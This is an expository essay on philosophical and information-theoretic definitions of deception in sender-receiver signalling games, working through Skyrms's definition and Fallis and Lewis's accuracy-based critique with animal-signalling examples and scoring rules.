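# Information-theoretic definitions of deception in sender-receiver signalling games

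## Signalling games, and deception without intentions

A signalling game, or sender-receiver game, is a mathematical model of communication between two players. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The act and the state together determine what each player gets. Biologists, economists and philosophers use these games to study how signals come to carry information and how one player can use them to exploit another. In his book *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used these games to define deception without mentioning anyone's intentions or beliefs. Roughly, a signal is deceptive when it systematically moves probabilities away from the truth in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Such definitions are information-theoretic in that they describe a signal by how it changes the probabilities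 of the states. Other philosophers soon applied Skyrms's definition, and several concluded that one part or another of it was wrong.

### The traditional definition and what it leaves out

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Philosophers who accept something like this still disagree about the details. James Mahon, for instance, rejects six definitions and then repairs one of them. His repaired version keeps the intention and the false belief, and adds that the deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false.

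Fallis and Lewis give two reasons for wanting a broader definition. The first is that a deceptive signal, like a weather report, can make something seem likelier without convincing you of it. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand may not persuade an opponent that the hand is strong, but may leave him doubtful enough to fold. It would be odd to deny that the bluff was deceptive just because he never quite believed it.

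The second reason concerns intention. A peacock's tail conveys information about the peacock, but the peacock didn't grow it with the intention of changing what others believe. Many insects have evolved an appearance that misleads predators, and certain female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. These insects presumably have no intentions about what other animals believe. Skyrms wanted a theory that also covered bacteria, which send and receive signals too.

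Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, offer some reasons against reserving the word "deception" for creatures with minds and treating these cases as deception in name only. Biologists already rely on intuitions about human deceivers when they decide which animals to call deceptive, so the literatures on human and animal deception are less separate than they look. And in some species nobody can say with confidence whether the deception is intentional. Subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys, for example, give predator alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and gives the callers better access to food. It is very hard to establish whether the callers intend to produce a false belief, so a definition that depends on the answer leaves the case undecided.

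Whether animals have intentions and beliefs may not matter much to a biologist. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, point out that the costs and benefits of a false alarm, to the caller and to those who respond, ought to be the same whether or not the caller can form an intention and the others a belief, and natural selection acts on those costs and benefits. Following the biologist Marc Hauser, they call behaviour that has the effects of deception "functional deception", and keep "intentional deception" for the kind that involves mental states. They don't object to researchers studying intentional deception to learn about animal minds. Those researchers are asking a different question, for which a definition without intentions would be useless.

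### The sender-receiver game

The model comes from the philosopher David Lewis (not Peter J. Lewis, Fallis's co-author). In *Convention* (1969), Lewis wanted to explain how words could have conventional meanings without supposing that people had once met and agreed on them. *Communication and Representation* (2020) retells one of his illustrations. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see how the British army is coming, but Paul Revere, who has to act on this information, cannot. They agree on one lantern in the tower if the army comes by land and two if it comes by sea. The sexton has a rule for how many lanterns to hang, given what he sees. Revere has a rule for what to do, given the number of lanterns, and together the two rules lead him to the right act for the army's route.

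In general, a signalling game has a set of states, a set of signals and a set of acts. Nature picks the state at random, with fixed probabilities. The sender and the receiver each have a payoff function, which assigns a payoff to each combination of state and act. (If signals are costly, payoffs also depend on the signal, but most of the literature on deception treats signals as free.) A sender's strategy gives the probability of each signal in each state, and a receiver's strategy gives the probability of each act after each signal.

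Suppose that a flock of birds has a lookout. There are two states, hawk and no hawk, and for now they are equally likely. The lookout has two signals, a sharp call and a soft call, and the flock has two acts, to flee or to go on feeding. Everyone wants the flock to flee from hawks and to feed otherwise, so the payoffs, with the lookout's written first, are these:

| | Flee | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
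| No hawk | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lookout is good at the job but jumpy. When there is a hawk she gives the sharp call nine times in ten and the soft call once in ten. When there is no hawk she still gives the sharp call three times in ten, perhaps because of pigeons. What does a sharp call tell the flock? Before the call, the probability of a hawk (the prior) is 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the probability after it (the posterior):

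P(hawk | sharp) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

By the same calculation, the probability of a hawk after a soft call is 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125. The receiver's best response to a signal is the act with the highest expected payoff given the posterior. After a sharp call, fleeing has an expected payoff of 0.75 and feeding 0.25, so the flock should flee. After a soft call, feeding is better, with an expected payoff of 0.875 compared with 0.125 for fleeing. A flock that responds this way acts correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored the lookout.

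The best response depends on the prior and the payoffs as well as on how the lookout signals. If hawks are present only one time in ten, the sharp call raises the probability of a hawk from 0.1 to 0.25, but the flock should still keep feeding, so the signal changes the probabilities without changing the act. If escaping a real hawk is worth 5 instead of 1, however, fleeing after the sharp call has an expected payoff of 1.25, against 0.75 for feeding, so fleeing is best again even though a hawk is still unlikely.

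The birds need not do this arithmetic. Fallis and Lewis write that a receiver who plays a best response behaves as if he knew the sender's strategy, and that evolution or learning can produce the same behaviour in an animal that does not know it. The posterior follows from the prior and the sender's strategy. It differs from a receiver's credence, which is what a particular receiver believes after the signal. A credence may be mistaken, and a bacterium presumably does not have one.

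Artiga and Paternotte doubt that the sender-receiver model covers every case of deception, because on a common biological definition a signal works only if the receiver's response has evolved to fit it. A caterpillar whose tail end resembles a snake's face doesn't meet this definition, because birds did not evolve to respond to caterpillar tails. The objection is a problem for anyone who uses the biological definition and also counts mimicry as deception. It is weaker against the formal model, where a signal is anything the receiver can observe that the sender's strategy links to the state.

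### Equilibrium and evolution

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The jumpy lookout's strategy is not part of one. Given how the flock responds, she would do better to give the sharp call only when there is a hawk, and always then, which would raise everyone's average payoff from 0.8 to 1. The pair of strategies would then be a strict equilibrium, meaning that either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. Lewis used the term "signalling system" for an equilibrium like this, in which the act always matches the state. The game also has poor equilibria. If the lookout always gives the soft call and the flock always feeds, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is not strict, because the lookout could switch calls without lowering her payoff.

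Lewis assumed rational players who know each other's situation. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggests that this assumption limited the model's appeal to philosophers who hoped to explain meaning in natural terms, because it presupposes agents whose thoughts already have meaning. Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution and learning.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the biological notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, in a population that plays it, a few mutants playing any other strategy would do worse and die out. Skyrms gives their test in the chapter *Evolution*. Strategy S is stable if, for every alternative M, either S does better against S than M does, or the two do equally well against S and S does better against M than M does against itself. In games with equal numbers of states,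 signals and acts, the signalling systems are the only strategies that pass this test.

Stability of this kind does not tell us whether a population would ever get there. For that one needs a model of change, and the usual choice is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. In each generation a strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its own average payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population:

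new share = old share × (payoff of the strategy / average payoff).

A strategy that earns twice the average therefore doubles its share. The same equation describes a population in which individuals imitate whatever seems to work for others. "Payoff" then means whatever drives the imitation, not necessarily offspring.

With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture of strategies evolves into a signalling system. Signalling systems evolve less reliably when one state is much more common than the other. If state 1 obtains 90% of the time, receivers who ignore all signals and always do act 1 are right 90% of the time. Skyrms shows in the chapter *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that a population can settle into this behaviour, with no information passing. He had once called the emergence of meaning a moral certainty, but he retracts the claim in that chapter. People seem to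 learn to signal in simple cases. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) had small groups play these games and found that they quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant.

The convention a population ends up with is arbitrary. If the lookout gave the soft call for hawks and the sharp call otherwise, and the flock swapped its responses to match, every payoff would stay the same. According to Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, this symmetry is what makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional. A signal therefore has no meaning apart from the sender's and receiver's strategies. A sharp call from our lookout is evidence of a hawk only because she gives it more often when there is one, and it would not be evidence of any state if she gave it in every state.

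This makes it hard to define deception as saying something false. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a speaker who says "dog" and points at a dog four times out of five, and at a tree the fifth time. The speaker could be lying one time in five, or the word could mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree". The bare model favours the second reading because it contains only the frequency with which the word goes with each thing. A definition of deception for these games has to start from the probabilities or rely on some further fact that settles what a signal means.

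### What the sender's benefit is for

The biologists Searcy and Nowicki start from a definition that Mitchell proposed in 1986. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not the case. For example, a receiver flees when it hears an alarm call, because such calls usually accompany a predator, but there is no predator. Mitchell noticed that this definition also covers callers that have simply made a mistake. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add the condition that the receiver's response must benefit the signaller. If it does not, they classify the case as error.

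The flock example shows what the addition does. When our lookout gives the sharp call with no hawk about, the probability of the true state falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the call is misleading on any reasonable account. The flock flees, and everyone, including the lookout, gets 0 instead of the 1 that a soft call would have brought, so the call was a mistake. Suppose instead that she gets 2 when the flock flees with no hawk about, because she eats what the others leave behind. If she calls as often as before, the flock's posterior is the same and so is its best response. But the false alarm now gives her a higher payoff than a soft call would, which is close to the capuchin case. The signal and its effect on the probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the sender's payoff distinguishes the deception from the mistake.

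According to Fallis and Lewis, the functional definitions share the core idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that the sender benefits from sending. They attribute this view to Skyrms, to Hauser, to Searcy and Nowicki, and to Sober (1994), whose essay *The primacy of truth-telling and the evolution of lying* starts from Kant's thought that everyone could be truthful but not everyone could lie. The traditional definition excludes accidental misleading by requiring intention. The benefit condition is meant to exclude accidents where there are no intentions. Beneficial behaviour becomes more frequent through selection or learning, so if misleading the receiver benefits the sender, there is a mechanism that keeps the misleading signal in use.

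Mitchell was uneasy about the idea of benefit because he thought people had borrowed it from human affairs and applied it to animals according to what an observer believes is good for them. Searcy and Nowicki have a fair answer for evolutionary cases. They say an animal benefits from an action if the action increases the representation of its genes in later generations, a definition that applies to frogs in the same way as to people.

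Artiga and Paternotte raise a harder objection. They agree that any definition must separate deception from error, but deny that benefit is the right way to do it. They describe hypothetical animals whose deceptive signals reduce their own fitness but persist because they help relatives enough to compensate. Fallis and Lewis reply that the sender's genes still benefit, and that Skyrms meant his notion of benefit to be broad enough to include this. The reply seems adequate for kin, but it does not cover people who deceive others and gain nothing. Fallis and Lewis concede that the framework may not capture such cases, but maintain that people who mislead others typically do so because they gain by it. Artiga and Paternotte accept this tendency but refuse to make it part of the definition. They would call a trait deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state, regardless of who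 gains or loses.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Fallis and Lewis admit that a definition should ideally say what a thing is without explaining why it occurs. They make an exception for deceptive signals, which differ from merely misleading ones because there is some explanation for why senders send them. On this view, benefit matters as a sign that such an explanation exists. If a payoff technically satisfied the benefit clause but did nothing to keep the signal in use, the clause would fail to exclude a signal that misleads by accident.

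## Skyrms's definition: content, misinformation and deception

A benefit to the sender can separate deception from error only if we already know which signals mislead. Skyrms identifies misleading signals using information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon began in 1948 to study communication over imperfect channels. In the draft of *Signals*, he proposes replacing ill-defined questions about what words mean with clearer ones about the information that signals carry. He measures this information by how much a signal changes the probabilities of the states. His definition of deception combines these changes with the players' payoffs.

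### Information, content and quantity

The information that a signal carries in favour of a particular state is

log2 (posterior probability of the state / prior probability of the state).

The logarithm is to base 2, so a signal that doubles the probability of a state carries 1 bit in favour of that state, a signal that halves it carries −1 bit, and a signal that leaves it unchanged carries 0 bits. The jumpy lookout's sharp call raised the probability of a hawk from 0.5 to 0.75, so it carries log2 1.5, or 0.585 bits, in favour of a hawk. It also halved the probability that there was no hawk, so it carries −1 bit in favour of that state.

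Skyrms defines the informational content of a signal as the list, or vector, of these numbers, one for each state. With "hawk" first, the content of the sharp call is (0.585, −1). The soft call lowers the probability of a hawk to 0.125 and raises the probability of no hawk to 0.875, so its content is (−2, 0.807).

Philosophers usually think of content as something one can put in a that-clause, such as "that there is a hawk". Neither of the lookout's calls has such content, because neither rules anything out. Skyrms calls such content propositional and treats it as a special case. If a signal reduces the probability of a state to zero, the entry for that state is minus infinity, and we can put the content into words by naming the states that remain. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, give the example of a signal that eliminates all but the second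 of four equally likely states. Its content is (−∞, 2, −∞, −∞), or in words, "state 2". The philosopher Fred Dretske, who brought Shannon's ideas into the philosophy of mind, had held that a signal has content only if it raises the probability of some state to one. Skyrms's definition also covers signals that only make a state more likely.

To get a single amount of information, Skyrms averages the entries in the list and weights each by the posterior probability of its state:

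quantity of information = sum over all states of: posterior × log2 (posterior / prior).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. States with a posterior of zero add nothing to the sum, even though their logarithm is minus infinity. The divergence is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits, for the sharp call and about 0.46 bits for the soft call. The soft call carries more information because the lookout rarely gives it when there is a hawk, whereas pigeons often set off the sharp one. These formulas are now widely used. *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix 2025) refers to the standard information-theoretic tools of the signalling-game literature.

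The amount of information in a signal doesn't depend on whether the signal benefits anyone. Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about the state and about the receiver's act, and he points out that both can be at their maximum while the receiver always does the wrong thing. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds it surprising that payoffs play no role in this analysis, since what the players want to communicate plausibly depends on their interests. In Skyrms's definition of deception, payoffs matter only in the clauses about benefit and expense.

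### Should content be the change or the result?

Godfrey-Smith objects that the content of a signal should concern how the world is, or probably is, and not how the signal has changed the probabilities. He suggests taking the posteriors as the content, which for the sharp call would be (0.75, 0.25). He argues that a signal can't guide action unless the receiver can learn from it how probable each state is, and that a receiver who can learn this has no further use for knowing how much the probabilities have moved.

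The flock example supports him. When hawks are present only one time in ten, the sharp call carries 1.32 bits in favour of a hawk, more than twice the 0.585 bits it carries when they are present half the time. Yet with the original payoffs, the flock should ignore the call when hawks are that rare. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to action. Anyone who knows the prior can work out the posterior from the change, so Skyrms's list loses nothing that a well-informed receiver would need, but the best response still depends on the posterior.

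Under Godfrey-Smith's proposal, a signal that changes no probabilities carries no information but still has a definite content, given by its list of posteriors. He admits this is awkward but thinks it is harmless if other signals do change the probabilities. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of a 50% chance of rain is still a forecast, as long as the forecaster says something else on other days. Shea and colleagues also use the posteriors, but stipulate that a signal has no informational content if it changes no probabilities.

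Godfrey-Smith doubts that we need to choose one list as *the* content, since a signal can be related to the world in several ways that matter for different purposes. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) draw a different distinction, between a signal's propositional content and the information it carries, because a signal that meant only whatever it was correlated with could never be false.

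The dispute does not directly undermine the definition of deception, because deciding whether a signal moved a probability the wrong way requires both the prior and the posterior, whichever list one calls the content. But if the content is the posterior, it is natural to ask how close it is to the truth, and several critics would ask that instead of Skyrms's question.

### Posterior and credence

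As Shea and colleagues explain, saying that a signal "changes" the probability of a state means only that the state's probability given the signal differs from its probability without it. It does not mean that the signal causally influences the state, and the lookout's call has no effect on whether there is a hawk. Fallis and Lewis would say that for the lookout, who has seen the sky, the probability of a hawk is already either zero or one.

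The posterior doesn't depend on what the receiver believes, or on whether any bird is listening. A young bird that has never experienced a false alarm might be certain of a hawk after every sharp call, but the posterior would still be 0.75. Skyrms's definition can apply to bacteria because it uses this posterior rather than the receiver's beliefs.

It also allows for deception of receivers who know the sender's strategy. Fallis and Lewis assume in their examples that the receiver plays a best response to that strategy, so that the deception doesn't depend on the receiver being ill-informed or irrational. A poker player can surely deceive an opponent who knows that he bluffs, since the opponent may know exactly how often large bets come from weak hands without knowing whether a particular bet does.

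A drawback of this choice is that it ignores a gullible receiver's false beliefs. Suppose the lookout gives the sharp call in every state, and a newcomer to the flock takes it as proof of a hawk and flees. The posterior equals the prior, so by Skyrms's standard the call has not moved any probability in the wrong direction, although most people would say the newcomer had a false belief. The definition could use the newcomer's credences instead, but it would then no longer cover organisms that have no credences.

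### The four parts of the definition

For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it moves the probability of some state in the wrong direction, either by lowering the probability of the true state or by raising the probability of a false one. In the passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, he is willing to speak of deception when misinformation is "sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". So there are four conditions for a signal to be deceptive in a given state:

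1. The signal contains misinformation.
2. The sender sends it systematically.
3. The sender benefits.
4. The receiver pays a cost.

We can tell from the content vector whether the first condition is met. There is misinformation if the entry for the true state is negative or the entry for any other state is positive. The same signal, with the same content, can therefore contain misinformation on one occasion and none on another. The sharp call, with content (0.585, −1), contains none when there is a hawk. When there is no hawk, it contains misinformation because it raises the probability of the false state and lowers that of the true one.

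With only two states, a signal that raises the probability of the false state must lower the probability of the true one, because the probabilities add up to one. With three or more states, a signal can raise the probability of the true state and of a false state at the same time. Godfrey-Smith notes that many signals will therefore contain both accurate information and misinformation.

The definition sets no threshold for how often a sender must send misinformation for it to be systematic. The natural reading is that sending the signal in that state must be part of the sender's strategy rather than a one-off mistake.

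Benefit and expense are harder to define, because a player is better or worse off only relative to some other situation, and Skyrms's definition doesn't specify one. Fallis and Lewis infer that he compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain (the full-information baseline). The inference seems sound, because in a comment on one of his games, quoted by Godfrey-Smith, Skyrms contrasts the act the receiver chooses with the acts she would choose if she had accurate knowledge of the state.

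A receiver can never do better than this baseline, because it is the payoff he would get if he knew the state and chose the best act for it. The fourth condition therefore holds whenever the signal leads him to choose an act with a lower payoff than that.

When a lookout raises a false alarm and eats what the others leave behind, the alarm meets all four conditions, if three times in ten counts as systematic. It lowers the probability of the true state and gives the lookout 2 and the flock 0, compared with the full-information baseline of 1 each. A lookout who is merely jumpy gets 0 from the same call, so the third condition fails.

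### A game with three states

Skyrms illustrates his definition with a game in which the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. Fallis and Lewis add a story to go with it. The senders are females of a simple animal species and the receivers are males. A female is terrestrial (state 1), amphibious (state 2) or purely aquatic (state 3), and each is equally likely. The male can't tell which she is, but he has to choose where to mate: on dry land (act 1), in the water (act 2) or on the beach (act 3). The payoffs, with the female's first, are these:

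| | Act 1: land | Act 2: water | Act 3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2: amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3: purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

An aquatic female and the male both want the water. The male does best on land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one, but both these females much prefer the beach. The beach is nearly as good for the male, at 8 instead of 10, so he will go there if he can't tell which of the two he has met.

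Suppose females send signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and signal 2 in state 3. Signal 1 rules out state 3 and raises the probabilities of states 1 and 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 each, a factor of 1.5. Its content vector is therefore (0.585, 0.585, −∞), and it carries 0.585 bits of information. Signal 2 makes state 3 certain, so its content vector is (−∞, −∞, 1.585) and it carries 1.585 bits. In words, signal 1 means "terrestrial or amphibious" and signal 2 means "purely aquatic".

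The male's expected payoffs follow from the posteriors:

| | Posteriors for states 1, 2, 3 | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| After signal 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| After signal 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first row gives the priors. Without a signal, the male should choose the water. His best response is the beach after signal 1 and the water after signal 2. The female then gets 10 in every state, the most she can get in the game, so she has no reason to change her strategy. The male is playing his best response, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. If there are only these two signals, the equilibrium is strict, because any change by either player would lower that player's payoff.

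This equilibrium favours the sender, with the female getting 10 on average and the male 8.7. With three signals, the game has another equilibrium, in which each type of female sends a different one. The male then always picks his best act and gets 10, while the female averages only 4.7. She can't do better just by switching signals, because the male doesn't respond to any of the three by going to the beach.

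Now take an amphibious female who sends signal 1 in the first equilibrium. Does she deceive the male?

- The signal raises the probability of state 1, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2. That is enough for misinformation, even though the probability of the true state rises by the same amount.
- Amphibious females send signal 1 every time, as part of a stable strategy. This must count as systematic if anything does.
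- The female gets 10 on the beach. If the male had known that she was amphibious, he would have chosen the water and she would have got 2.
- The male gets 8 on the beach. With full information he would have got 10.

All four conditions therefore hold, so signal 1 in state 2 is deceptive on Skyrms's definition. Signal 1 is also deceptive in state 1, where it raises the probability of state 2 and the payoffs are the same. An aquatic female does not deceive anyone, since signal 2 raises only the probability of the true state. Skyrms used a modified version of this game to argue that deception could be universal and still persist at equilibrium.

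Many readers will feel that the amphibious female has only been vague. Godfrey-Smith denies that this is deception, as do Shea and colleagues. Skyrms's definition counts it as deception only because a signal can misinform by raising the probability of a false state. If misinformation required the probability of the true state to fall, signal 1 would contain none.

Fallis and Lewis describe a variant with three signals in which the probability of the true state does fall. Terrestrial females send signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 the rest of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send signal 3. In effect, females of the first two types usually name their own type but sometimes name the other. (The same frequencies would result if seven in nine females of each of these two types always named their own type and the rest always named the other.) After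 signal 1 the posteriors are (7/9, 2/9, 0). The male expects a payoff of about 7.8 on land and 8 on the beach, so he still goes to the beach. He would switch to land if the probability of state 1 rose above 0.8.

When an amphibious female sends signal 1 in this variant, she lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9 and raises that of state 1 from 1/3 to 7/9. The payoffs are still 10 for her and 8 for the male. The signal carries more information than in the original game, 0.82 bits compared with 0.585, but it now makes the wrong state the most probable. On Skyrms's definition, she deceives the male in both versions.

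## When a signal misleads: accuracy in place of misinformation

Fallis and Lewis accept that the amphibious female deceives the male when her signal makes it likely that she is terrestrial. They deny that she deceives him in Skyrms's original equilibrium, where the signal only leaves open whether she is amphibious or terrestrial. In their view, Skyrms can't distinguish these cases because his misinformation clause includes signals that don't mislead anyone. They want to replace the clause with a test of whether the signal makes the probabilities less accurate overall.

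### The shell game

Suppose a street performer hides a ball under the second of three cups. Not knowing where it is, you turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities for the three cups change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The probability that the ball is under the first cup has risen, and since the ball isn't there, this is misinformation by Skyrms's standard. But all you have learned is that the third cup is empty, which is true. Fallis and Lewis argue convincingly that eliminating a false possibility is progress wherever the ball is.

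The probabilities shift in exactly the same way when an amphibious female sends signal 1 in Skyrms's original equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis conclude that this signal doesn't mislead the male and therefore doesn't deceive him. The same problem arises in other games. When a signal rules out a false state, that state's probability is redistributed among the remaining states, and unless only the true state is left, some of it will usually go to other false states. Skyrms's clause therefore applies to many signals that are informative but don't fully identify the true state.

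Skyrms called signals of this kind half-truths. Godfrey-Smith replies that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". Put into words, signal 1 means that the female is terrestrial or amphibious. This is true but weaker than what she knows, and Godfrey-Smith denies that saying something weaker than you could have said is deceptive. We usually call a true remark a half-truth when it leaves a false impression, and signal 1 leaves the male with none. However, Godfrey-Smith's point applies only if we can put the signal into words, and it leaves open how to treat signals that rule nothing out, such as the jumpy lookout's calls.

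Skyrms's clause also has the odd result that a shift in probabilities and its exact reversal can both count as misinformation. Suppose that state 1 is true and the probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation, because state 2 is false and has become more likely. If further evidence then moves the probabilities straight back, this is misinformation too, because state 3 is false and has become more likely.

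Fallis and Lewis admit that this is not a contradiction, but they add a stranger case in which the probabilities move from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) instead of moving back. The probability of state 3 rises from 1/5 to 1/4, so this move is misinformation too. Yet the overall move, from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), raises the probability of the true state and lowers that of both false ones, which is an improvement by anyone's standard, including Skyrms's. Two pieces of evidence can mislead separately and inform together, but normally that is because the later piece doesn't mislead someone who already has the earlier one, whereas Skyrms's clause implies that here it does.

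Skyrms treats "misinformation" and "misleading information" as the same thing, and his definition of deception has no other clause to establish that the signal misled the receiver. So we can't defend his definition by saying that the odd results are harmless because a signal can contain some misinformation without being misleading on balance, as a good newspaper contains some errors. To establish that a signal misled the receiver, we need to assess the signal as a whole.

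### Measuring inaccuracy

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities of the states less accurate. To apply this test we need a scoring rule, which is a formula for how far a set of probabilities lies from the truth. Formal epistemologists, who study belief using probability theory, have proposed several. The two that matter most here are the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule:

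logarithmic inaccuracy = −log2 (probability of the true state)

Brier inaccuracy = sum over all states of: (probability of the state − truth value)²

The truth value is 1 for the true state and 0 for every other state. On both rules, an inaccuracy of zero means certainty in the truth, and higher numbers are worse. (*Accuracy and the Imps* gives versions that divide by the number of propositions. This changes the size of the scores, but not which of two sets of probabilities over the same states is more accurate.)

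The logarithmic rule fits well with the rest of Skyrms's theory. Godfrey-Smith suggests treating a signal's posteriors as an estimate of the truth and measuring the estimate's error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Skyrms himself uses. Since the actual state has true probability 1 and the others 0, every term in the sum but one disappears, leaving the logarithmic rule. If the posteriors are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and state 2 is true, the signal is one bit away from the truth. On this rule, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state, that is, when that state's entry in Skyrms's content vector is negative. Adopting the rule would keep the half of Skyrms's misinformation clause about lowering the probability of the true state and drop the half about raising the probabilities of false ones.

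The Brier rule also takes account of how the probability is spread over the false states. If state 2 is true and all three states have a probability of 1/3, the Brier inaccuracy is (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.667. The table compares these equal thirds with the posteriors after each of the amphibious female's two signals:

| Probabilities when state 2 is true | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
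| Before any signal: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| After signal 1 in the original equilibrium: (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| After signal 1 in the variant: (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 2.170 | 1.210 |

Signal 1 improves accuracy in the original equilibrium and misleads in the variant, whichever rule is used. The variant is Fallis and Lewis's own example of a misleading signal. Its sender uses a mixed strategy, choosing between signals at random with fixed probabilities. An amphibious female sends signal 1, and so misleads the male, only two times in nine. Otherwise she sends signal 2, which raises the probability of the true state to 7/9 and lowers the inaccuracy to 0.36 on the logarithmic rule and 0.10 on the Brier rule.

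Fallis and Lewis didn't want this example to depend on a particular scoring rule. With two states there is no difficulty, because nothing offsets a fall in the probability of the true state. With three states, something might. Signal 1 makes the true state less likely, but it also eliminates state 3, which is false. How do we know that the benefit doesn't outweigh the cost? They answer by way of a set of probabilities that lies in between, (2/3, 1/3, 0):

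- (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than (2/3, 1/3, 0), because it gives less probability to the true state and at least as much to each false one.
- (2/3, 1/3, 0) is no more accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both give the true state 1/3, and they differ only in how they divide the rest. If the division doesn't affect accuracy, they are equally accurate. If it does, it is surely worse to pile everything onto one false state.
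- So (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The example does not depend on the fraction 7/9. Let x be the probability that a terrestrial female sends signal 1, and y the probability that an amphibious female does. If both lie between 1/5 and 4/5, the male goes to the beach after either signal 1 or signal 2, and the strategies form an equilibrium. Signal 1 then lowers the probability of state 2 whenever x is more than twice y. Martínez tests a signal from a different strategy in the same game, with posteriors of (0.7, 0.3, 0) when state 2 is true. The probability of the true state falls only slightly, from 0.333 to 0.3, but the signal counts as misleading under the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules. The spherical rule divides the probability of the true state by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

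The accuracy test also removes the puzzle about reversed shifts. When state 1 is true, Brier inaccuracy falls from 0.667 for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to 0.56 for (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and 0.375 for (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A scoring rule assigns a single number to each set of probabilities, so if a shift in one direction lowers accuracy, its reversal must raise it.

### Where the scoring rules disagree

Suppose the females in Skyrms's game mix their signals more evenly. Terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 0.35 and signal 2 with probability 0.65, and amphibious females do the reverse. The male still goes to the beach after either signal, and every female gets 10, so this too is an equilibrium. When a terrestrial female sends signal 1, his posteriors are (0.35, 0.65, 0), and state 1 is true. Does she mislead him?

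The sender does not mislead the receiver under the logarithmic rule, because his inaccuracy falls from 1.585 to 1.515 as the probability of the true state rises slightly. She does mislead him under the Brier rule, since his inaccuracy rises from 0.667 to 0.845. The other parts of Skyrms's definition hold, as they did in the original equilibrium, so whether she deceives him depends entirely on the scoring rule.

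Both verdicts have some merit. The male now gives the true state a higher probability than before, and he has ruled out a false one. But he previously considered the three states equally likely, and now he considers a false one the most likely. When a signal rules out one of three equally likely states, accuracy improves on the logarithmic rule if the probability of the true state ends up above 0.333, and on the Brier rule if it ends up above about 0.423. The two rules give different verdicts when the probability falls between these figures.

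The rules can also disagree in the other direction when the starting probabilities are less even. Suppose state 1 is true and the receiver's probabilities go from (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). The logarithmic rule counts this as a loss because the true state has become less likely. The Brier rule counts it as a small gain, with the penalty falling from 0.86 to 0.84, because the receiver no longer puts most of its probability on one false state.

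Fallis and Lewis report that several epistemologists have defended the logarithmic rule and many others the Brier rule, and they take no side because nothing in their paper depends on it. Their examples don't depend on the choice, but their definition can't settle the case of the terrestrial female until someone picks a rule. They concede at the end that it is not yet clear how to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a signal to be misleading. The Brier rule is the most popular measure, according to Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), but Randall McCutcheon observes that many researchers are implicitly pluralists about scoring rules. A pluralist could do what Fallis and Lewis in effect do, and say that a signal clearly misleads if it counts as misleading under every reasonable rule, and that it falls in a grey area if reasonable rules give different results.

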